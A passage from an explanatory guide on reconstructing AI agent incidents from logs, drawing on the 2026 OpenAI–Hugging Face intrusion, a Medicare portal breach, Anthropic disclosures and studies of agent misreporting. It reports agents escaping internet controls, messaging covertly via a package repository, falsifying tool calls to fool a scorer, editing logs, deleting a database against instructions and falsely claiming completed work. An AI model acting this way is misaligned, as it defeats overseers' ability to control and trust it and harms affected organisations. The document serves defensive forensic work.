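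The calculation assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second, but two logs often miss the same kind of action. Suppose a script also carried out 40 actions on a remote server, where neither log could record them. The counts of 80, 60 and 48 would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 100. But the true total would be 140, and the logs would contain 66% of it, not the 92% that the estimate implies.

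The estimate is also too low when both logs merely tend to miss the same kind of action. Suppose a job has 50 slow actions, of which each log records 90%, and 50 very brief ones, of which each records 30%. Each log then contains 45 + 15 = 60 actions. On average, 40.5 + 4.5 = 45 actions will be in both logs, so the estimate is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, although the agent took 100 actions. Most of the actions in each log are slow ones, which are also likely to be in the other log, so the overlap is large and makes both logs look more complete than they are.

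If the logs specialise in different kinds of action, the error goes the other way. A tool gateway and a recorder of shell commands may have almost no entries in common, and the formula then gives a total that is far too high. Making a separate estimate for each kind of action reduces both errors, as long as both logs cover that kind. Pairing logs that fail for different reasons, such as a transcript and a cloud provider's log, also helps. If both logs could miss the same actions, the investigator should present the result as a minimum.

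### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and most of them used a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. They got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

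OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days in July and August to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

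The main evidence comes from three records.

| Record | Where it came from | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a package repository | The agents wrote them; OpenAI copied them on 20 July | About 1.2 million entries | 8 to 19 July |
| Transcripts | OpenAI's systems recorded them | About 1,300 | Almost all from 7 to 13 July |
| List of the attackers' actions | Hugging Face reconstructed it | About 17,600 actions | 9 to 13 July |

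The package repository was a server from which the agents could install software. Nobody had set it up as a log or a messaging service, but the agents found they could leave notes there for one another. OpenAI's copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million had the prefix that the agents used for messages. About 87% of those 1.2 million were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files. METR counted just over 70,000 messages and files, so an investigator who counted every item with the prefix as a separate message would overstate the total by a factor of about 17.

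Hugging Face compiled its list while responding to the attack. Its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents or which model had attacked it. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which puts the recovered actions into about 6,280 groups. The daily totals add up to 17,613, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

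Much of this evidence came from the agents' own logs. Hugging Face retrieved some of these while stopping the intrusion, from a third party's computing environment that the agents had been using as a base. It then matched the logged commands with records from its own servers. Actions that reached those servers can therefore appear in both sets of records, but earlier steps may appear only in the agents' logs. Hugging Face describes the list as the actions it could recover, so the true number may be higher.

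The number also doesn't measure damage. The list begins two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Stealing private datasets fits either motive, so the agents' actions alone could not have shown which one they had.

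### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. At that point OpenAI had no indication that this activity was related to the intrusion.

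While following up the alert, OpenAI found that its agents had stored files, including credentials for Hugging Face, in an account at an outside storage service that its report calls Organization 1. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says that OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's report says that Hugging Face had already replaced two credentials. Hugging Face had also found the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package repository and the same account at Organization 1.

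| Shared detail | In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Among the files the agents had stored | Already replaced in response to the intrusion | Two attackers found or stole the same credentials |
| Hostname | OpenAI's own package repository | In the evidence of the intrusion | An attacker planted the name to mislead |
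| Storage account | The agents' store for files | In the evidence of the intrusion | Two attackers used the same exposed login |

Any one of these matches could have an innocent explanation. For example, the login for the storage account had been publicly exposed, so someone else could have used it too. But all three together are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

This kind of comparison is a good place to start because none of the matches required either company to understand the other's logs. The companies don't have to exchange secrets either, because each can send hashes of the credentials it has found, and credentials are usually too long and random to guess. By 17 July, OpenAI's package repository contained thousands of messages about attacking Hugging Face, so a search for that name might have found the connection three days earlier.

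### How complete the transcripts were

METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much of the activity these transcripts covered, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the package repository and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for matches the search missed, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

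The 285 transcripts were long and full of relevant events, so a reader could have mistaken them for a complete record. Because of the test, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. It selected these based only on whether the agent had used the part of the repository where the messages were.

With the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts, METR drew another 100 messages at random, leaving out file fragments. An AI analyst found the exact tool call behind 93 of them. It attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and it could not place the last one. The reasons for the failures were mostly gaps in the transcripts:

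- three messages came from after the point where the agent's transcript ended;
- two came from a period that a container reset had removed;
- one came from a script that an agent had started, at a time the analyst could not determine;
- one had no known explanation.

(These add up to seven instead of six, perhaps because one message fits two descriptions.)

From this, METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. If 93 of 100 sampled messages are traceable, the share among all messages could reasonably be anywhere from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that 3% to 4% of activity was lost through container resets broadly supports METR's conclusion.

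Most of the transcripts were missing a little. When a container reset removed recent steps from a transcript, the agent's memory also returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed in the repository. One agent later found messages there that it did not remember sending. Neither that agent nor its transcript could have supplied the missing steps, and the only trace of them was in the repository, which nobody had intended as a record.

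The 90% figure refers to messages on one board, not to the share of the attack that the transcripts contain. Agents also communicated elsewhere in the repository and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the communication that went through the repository, which METR considered plausible but did not check carefully. The selection rule also means that an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. Comparing the two records would not reveal that omission, and the overlap estimate has the same limitation.

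The figure also applies only to the period that OpenAI set for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and in practice only to the last week of that period. On 6 July, after an earlier security problem, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the repository. OpenAI says that the switch erased the messages on the board and that it preserved the old system's storage. METR saw only one transcript and no board messages from before the switch.

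### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't add them with the time and computing power available. Without these timestamps, nobody could tell which of two agents had made a discovery first or match a tool call with an entry in another log.

METR reconstructed the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance because a web server's reply included the date. It estimated the times in between by counting steps. If step 100 happened at 14:00 and step 160 at 14:30, the method puts step 120 at 14:10. This assumes that every step takes equally long, so a program that ran for 20 minutes would shift the estimates around it.

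To check the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

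These errors are small enough for an hourly chart of activity, but too large for working out which of two agents acted first if they acted only a minute apart, or for matching a tool call to a server's log by time alone. In one case, an agent appeared to have altered a record before the message board existed. METR thinks this was a mistake and suspects that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the action was not an alteration. This work is unnecessary if the harness writes a timestamp for every step, as in the sample entry for the deleted contract.

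### Altered tool calls

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had falsified, so the transcript didn't match what had run or what it had returned. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI did not run such a check, so the agents had nothing to gain.

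All the falsified calls that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several cases the researchers knew of from other evidence. An earlier search for deception in general had found none of these alterations. More careful falsification would have been harder to notice, so METR doesn't rule it out.

Many agents also tried to edit or delete log files inside their containers, and some succeeded. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI produced those by a separate mechanism. METR found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in a real transcript, though it could not rule this out.

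OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. This is consistent with the 7% figure, because the attestation covers only what OpenAI's staff did with the transcripts before handing them over. It doesn't cover steps that a reset had already removed, or tool calls that an agent had falsified before they entered the transcript. A tamper-evident log would have the same limit.

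An investigator who finds one falsified call in a transcript has reason to distrust the later calls too, even if they look normal. The method the agents used left the preparations for a falsification visible, so she can look for the point where they began and treat everything before it as more reliable. To establish what happened after that point, she needs a record from a system the agent did not control.

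### AI analysts as a source of error

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full, since many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). METR gave most of the work to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which went through every transcript twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to delete messages. For each stretch of text, they listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote summaries. The researchers read selected passages themselves.

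The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts reported ten cases of agents that had considered alerting a human, but only three to six were real. They also wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

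METR found that the AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. Errors that consistently favour the agents don't cancel out over many transcripts, so the overall picture may be too favourable to them.

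GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying but could not rule it out. Another company's model would have been safer in this respect, but using it would have required sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts elsewhere.

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free and multiplied the limit on how fast METR could use them by ten. Few investigators could count on free credits or a higher limit. But without AI analysts, METR could not have done a similar investigation in the time it had.

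Hugging Face also used AI agents to read its logs, and estimates that the agents did in hours work that usually takes days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. An operator that plans to use AI for this work should therefore choose a model and test it on realistic logs before an incident.

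An investigator who uses an AI to read a log can test the AI by inserting a few invented entries into a copy of the log and checking whether it finds them. She can also require an entry number and an exact quotation for every claim, so that a simple program can check each citation against the log. This second check catches findings the AI made up, but not entries it missed.

To find omissions, a person has to read a random sample of the entries that the AI did not report. Suppose an AI reader goes through 10,000 entries and reports 50 as relevant. A person reads 300 of the other 9,950 and finds three that are relevant. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests the AI missed about 100 relevant entries, twice as many as it reported. Because the estimate rests on only three entries, the real number could be anywhere from about 20 to 290, but even 20 would be too many to ignore.

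Running a second AI reader and comparing the results is cheaper, and the overlap estimate can then be used. The estimate has the same weakness here, because two AI readers, especially two copies of one model, are likely to miss the same entries. Their agreement will then make the reading look more thorough than it was.

### A working order for an investigator

Experience with the July records suggests reconstructing an incident in the following order. For a job with seven tool calls, one person can do most of the work in an afternoon without AI analysts.

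1. Copy the records before anyone resets, restarts or cleans up a system. Note the time and a hash for each copy. OpenAI copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so METR couldn't exclude late changes.
2. List every system the agent could have touched, including those that nobody set up as logs. In July these included a package repository, a storage account and a third party's computing environment.
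3. For each record, write down which program made it, who could have changed it, what period it covers and how someone selected it.
4. Search all the records for credentials, hostnames and account names that occur in more than one. Ask outside companies to do the same with theirs.
5. Put all the entries on one clock, and give a margin of error for each time that is only an estimate.
6. Test how complete the records are before interpreting them. Use random samples, match in both directions and treat each kind of action separately.
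7. Read the records, and if AI does the reading, check a sample of what it reported and a sample of what it passed over.
8. For every event on which the conclusion depends, look for a second record from a system the agent could not alter. If there is none, write that next to the finding.

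## Weighing the record against what the agent and its operator report

For some events, the only account comes from the agent or the company that runs it. Even where good records exist, most people read only the agent's closing message, like the employee in the example who read "Done" and moved on. In 2026, several research groups tested how reliable these messages are by comparing them with evidence of what the agents had done.

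### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a collection of files and checked which ones they opened. The five tasks were to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of server infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for a task fitted into every model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The prompts included a request to explain how the agent had scoped its review.

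Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code. Each model made 20 attempts at each task, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks. That left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as read if any tool's output contained even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. The report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Another AI model sorted the reports into these groups, but a program determined from the transcripts which files the agent had opened.

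Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in each collection. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Those that admitted a gap missed 77%, but readers of their reports at least knew that the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Agents with subagents more often opened every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

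### Failed tasks reported as done

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A program then compares the final state of the system with the state the task called for. In a typical false report, the agent tells the customer that her refund has gone to her card when the database contains no refund.

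The last column of the table is calculated from Advani's figures, on the assumption that agents reported every success as a success.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | Failures reported as done | Reports of success that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 11% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% to 48% | About 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% (15 cases) | About 0.4% |

About a fifth of the failures ended with a message too ambiguous to classify, so the true shares could be higher.

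In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent could change the system, and nobody checked its work during the conversation. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. It seems plausible that an agent is less likely to end with a false success when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. But Advani studied only one domain of this kind, which also differs in other ways, and does not claim that the check caused the difference.

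A second test, AppWorld, has agents carry out tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, then write "success" or "fail" in a database field. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success" on completion, whatever the result. An operator who relies on a status field should therefore first check whether the agent ever writes anything but "success" in it.

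Advani also tested whether a second AI model could spot false reports by reading the whole run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of five models scored 0.64 on the customer-service runs. The models took confident closing language as a sign of success, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. So an operator can't replace a check of the final state with an AI that reads the transcript.

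### A planted program that agents seldom mentioned

The agents in both of these studies misreported the task itself. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents report a security problem that arises alongside the task. Each agent got a simple data-processing task in a folder that contained a small Python file with the same name as a module in Python's standard library, the ready-made code that comes with Python. A program started from that folder could load the planted file instead of the real module. The planted file then wrote a marker file to the disk and passed control to the real module, so the task continued as normal.

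A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. Fifteen models ran six trials each, and the planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. The agent mentioned the problem in its final report in only 13 of those 62. In three of the 13, it denied that the code had run, although the independent records showed 2, 6 and 19 executions.

Someone who inspected only the folder afterwards could also have drawn the wrong conclusion, because agents had deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwritten it in four.

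### How far the rates apply to ordinary use

None of these percentages describes agents in general. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They warn against applying their rates to all agents' work. Yang and colleagues put a trap in every trial, though few ordinary folders contain one, and ran only three trials per model in each of two conditions.

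Readers can also mistake the share of failures reported as successes for the share of success reports that are false. In Advani's customer-service runs, 36% of failures ended in a false report of success, but only about 7% of the reports of success were false because most runs succeeded.

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which searched 20,574 real coding-agent sessions for episodes where the developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it. An AI model found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that tests had passed or that an upload had succeeded.

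That comes to about 3,640 episodes. Because one session can contain several episodes, at most 18% of the sessions contained a false report that the developer noticed and complained about. The share of sessions with any false report may be higher than 18%, because developers don't notice every false report and sometimes fix the problem without comment. Between February 2025 and April 2026 the overall rate of episodes fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

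Two smaller studies also found false reports in more realistic settings, though neither gives a rate that an operator could use. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail in a live laboratory environment. Some agents reported that they had deleted confidential information, but it was still accessible. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which used routine tasks without any attack, such as onboarding employees and processing refunds. It reports that these tests also showed mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did.

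An operator can get a more useful figure by measuring its own agent. It could pick 100 reports of success at random and have someone check each result in the system the agent was meant to change. For the office agent, that would mean opening customers' folders and asking colleagues whether they got the emails. If seven of the reports are false, the agent's true rate of false success reports is probably between 3% and 14%.

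### Mistaken, incomplete or misleading

False reports can have different causes. The table shows three reports the office agent gave about its job. The first two are wrong or incomplete for different reasons, and the third contradicts something the agent had been told.

| Report | What the agent had received | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I emailed your colleague" | The mail tool's reply "sent"; the email bounced later | The agent is mistaken |
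| "The folder is tidy" | The result of its delete command | The agent leaves out the deletion |
| "The folder is tidy, and I deleted nothing" | The result of its delete command | The agent misleads the employee |

An investigator needs a transcript showing what the agent had received before it reported to tell a mistake from an omission or a false statement. The report alone is enough to tell an omission from a false statement. Neither the transcript nor the report shows whether the agent intended to deceive. An agent may contradict its own transcript because it lost track of a long job, or because the harness replaced the early steps with a summary.

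The studies differ in whether they can show that an agent had evidence its report was false. Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the agent's own transcript, so they could see that the agents that claimed a complete review had evidence to the contrary. They call both omissions and false claims "misleading" because of their effect on the user, and make no claim about intent. Advani compared reports with the final state of the system, which can show that a report is false but not whether the agent could have known.

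The planted code ran in 62 of Yang and colleagues' trials. In 46 of those, the agent wrote at some point that it had noticed something, such as the file's unusual side effect, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. So in at least 33 trials, the agent's report left out something it had already written down. In the other 16, the agent may never have noticed, or it may have noticed without writing it down, since models differ in how much of their reasoning they show.

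Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log in 48% of the episodes of misreporting they studied in ordinary use. The cause is clearer for the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts, which the agents made to fool a scorer they expected to read those transcripts.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call an agent's report "unfaithful" if it claims that the agent completed the task but the recorded steps don't support that conclusion. Of their 3,210 runs, 940 had unfaithful reports, but they balanced the collection on purpose, so this doesn't show how often such reports occur. They also trained a detector on the model's internal activity to catch unfaithful reports while the agent is still working. Because the detector learned from examples labelled by this definition, which doesn't consider intent, even a perfect one couldn't show whether the agent was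 lying.

This is enough for most investigations. The employee needs to know that the contract is gone, whatever the reason the agent didn't mention it. Whether the agent was mistaken or left something out matters more for preventing the next incident. If it was mistaken, it needs better replies from its tools. If it left something out, the harness can add a list of all changes, generated from the log, to every closing message.

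### What a log changes in 1,000 tasks

Suppose an agent is given 1,000 tasks. It completes 700 and reports all of them as done. It fails at the other 300 but reports 60% of those as done. The operator receives 700 + 180 = 880 reports of success, of which 180, or about 20%, are false.

Now suppose the operator compares every report of success with an independent log, and the log exposes 90% of the false ones.

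| | Agent's reports alone | Reports checked against the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of success that the operator accepts | 880 | 718 |
| False reports among them | 180 | 18 |
| Share that is false | 20% | 2.5% |

The check removes 162 false reports. The 18 that remain come from the kinds of action that the log covers poorly. If the log misses deletions inside scripts, most of the 18 may be about those deletions, and the check would then help an operator who worries mainly about deleted files less than the table suggests.

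The table also assumes that the log never contradicts a true report. If the log instead lacks the evidence for 5% of the 700 real successes, perhaps because some entries were lost, it disagrees with another 35 reports. The operator then has 197 disagreements to look into, and the agent is right in 35 of them, or 18%.

That share rises with a better agent. If the agent completes 950 of the 1,000 tasks and still reports 60% of its failures as done, it makes only 30 false reports. The same log exposes 27 of them but also contradicts about 48 true ones. The log's error rates haven't changed, but an operator who automatically believed it over the agent would now be wrong in nearly two thirds of the disagreements.

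### When the log is wrong

In the file reviews, agents often had subagents do part of the reading. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of its 100 runs. The command-line programs store subagents' actions in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues collected those separate records before counting anything. Someone with only the main transcript would have counted files read by subagents as unread and called some truthful reports false.

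Tang and colleagues had the same problem with conversation logs. Their AI model first proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second check discarded 46% of them. The researchers read 100 of the proposals and found two recurring errors. The model sometimes attributed a failure to the agent when the log lacked the relevant files or tool calls, and it sometimes flagged something that hadn't bothered the developer.

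A check of the final state can fail too. In one of the 90 trials by Yang and colleagues, a simple check found a file where the planted code would have written its marker, and wrongly reported that the code had run. The agent had inspected and rewritten the planted file, started Python from outside the folder, and saved its own report in the marker's place. If the agent had told the user that the planted code never ran, it would have been right, but the user could not have confirmed this from the folder's final state.

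In the contract example, the cloud storage log names the employee's account, so many readers would conclude that the employee deleted the file. If the agent says that it deleted the file, its report is more accurate than that conclusion.

When an agent reports an action that isn't in the log, the agent is probably wrong only if the log reliably records that kind of action. The investigator can check this by running test actions and seeing whether they appear in the log.

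### What an agent's own account can add

Some information is available only from the agent. If the investigator asks why it deleted the contract, the agent might answer that two files had nearly the same name and size. She can check the names and sizes, but not whether the similarity was the reason for the deletion, because the model writes its answer afterwards and may produce an explanation that merely fits the facts.

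An agent can also mention actions that no log covers, such as writing a temporary file that was lost when its container was reset. It can point an investigator to new places to search. If it says that it also copied the folder to another account, she can examine that account and find out within a few minutes whether the claim is true.

Admissions deserve more trust than claims of success, since the great majority of errors found in these studies make the agent's work look better than it was. The agents that admitted their review was incomplete had missed most of the planted defects, so the warning was useful. But an admission can still be partly wrong, as an incident from July 2025 shows.

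Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the application's live database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. When he questioned it, the agent correctly admitted the deletion, so he knew what to look for. It said it had panicked, which no log could confirm or refute. It also said he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. That was false, and he could have lost the data by believing it, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

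An investigator should question an agent early, before a reset or a summary removes information from its context. She should copy the transcript first, because her questions will add to it, and then question a copy of the session that has no tools, so that the agent can't change anything while it answers. An open question such as "List every file you changed, with its path and the number of the tool call" is better than a leading one such as "Did you delete the contract by mistake?" because it gives her details to compare with the log.

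### The Medicare portal

People outside the operator's company are in a weaker position than the employee. They usually can't question the agent or read its transcript, so they depend on what the operator tells them and on their own records.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

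| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent, which is researching medical spending, gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
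| 15 September | The team confirms that the vulnerability exists |

OpenAI found the incident by reviewing its own records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why Australian government systems had failed to detect the breach. Without OpenAI's report, Services Australia might never have learned of it.

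But OpenAI emailed its report at least 29 days after its internal record, and Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. The government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office. The email described a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like one of the many warnings about possible weaknesses that such an inbox receives.

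These delays affect the evidence as well as the politics. The email arrived 83 days after the break-in. If the agency had kept its web server's logs for 30 days, the entries for 19 June would already have been gone for more than seven weeks. With 90-day retention, they would have expired on 17 September, two days after the team confirmed the vulnerability. Anyone who receives such a notice should suspend automatic deletion before verifying the claims.

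Services Australia could check several of the email's claims against its own systems. The right-hand column lists records that this kind of web server can have if someone has switched them on and kept them.

| OpenAI's claim | Where the agency could check |
|---|---|
| The agent made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without a password | The web server's log of requests for that morning |
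| It read parts of internal program files and settings, and obtained a list of files | A log of file access; failing that, the size of the server's replies |
| It created a small test file and read it back | The file itself, or a backup made soon after 19 June |
| OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials | The database's log of queries, and whether this server could reach such records at all |
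| OpenAI found no evidence of ongoing access | Accounts, programs and scheduled tasks created since 19 June |

The test file would be especially useful because its name and time could link OpenAI's transcript to the agency's server, just as shared credentials linked the two Hugging Face investigations. By contrast, confirming the vulnerability in September shows that the agent could have got in as OpenAI described, but not what it took in June.

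The last two claims are harder to assess. The claim of "no evidence" of access to patient records is only as strong as the search behind it. Searching a complete transcript of every request and reply would support it strongly, because any patient records the agent accessed would appear in the replies. If the agent ran a script whose output never reached the transcript, finding nothing there would be much weaker evidence. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and "supporting evidence", and the transcript would be the most important part of that evidence.

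Like any operator, OpenAI also had an interest in how the incident looked, though this doesn't make its account false. It disclosed a break-in that nobody else had reported to the agency, and Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network. But an operator decides what to search for, what to call it and when to tell anyone, and an outsider who has only the finished account can't see those decisions. In this case, other people could examine part of the activity independently because Asymmetric Security found related traces of OpenAI's agents in public data.

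### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model also published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

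The earliest of these events was at least 91 days old when the public heard of it. Anthropic ran the evaluations, so it was best placed to hold the transcripts, while each organisation had whatever its own servers had logged. Such transcripts can show which commands the model sent and what came back, but not what happened on a stranger's computer after it installed the package, unless the package sent data back.

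People affected by the package had better ways of checking than Services Australia did. Anyone who knows the package's name and version can search installation logs, and a hash identifies copies even if they have been renamed. PyPI's operators could also look for downloads. Apart from the package's name, none of these checks depends on Anthropic's account, so an operator can make its report far more useful by publishing such details.

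An organisation that receives a notice of this kind should ask the operator for:

- the exact times, with the time zone, and the network addresses from which the requests came;
- the text of the requests and replies, with a hash of each file the operator hands over;
- the names of any files, accounts or packages the agent created;
- the period and the systems that the operator searched, and how it selected the transcripts;
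- a list of records that had expired or that a container reset had removed.

An operator is most likely to leave out the last two items. Without them, the organisation can't tell whether "we found no evidence" means that the operator examined a complete record or that it had little left to examine.
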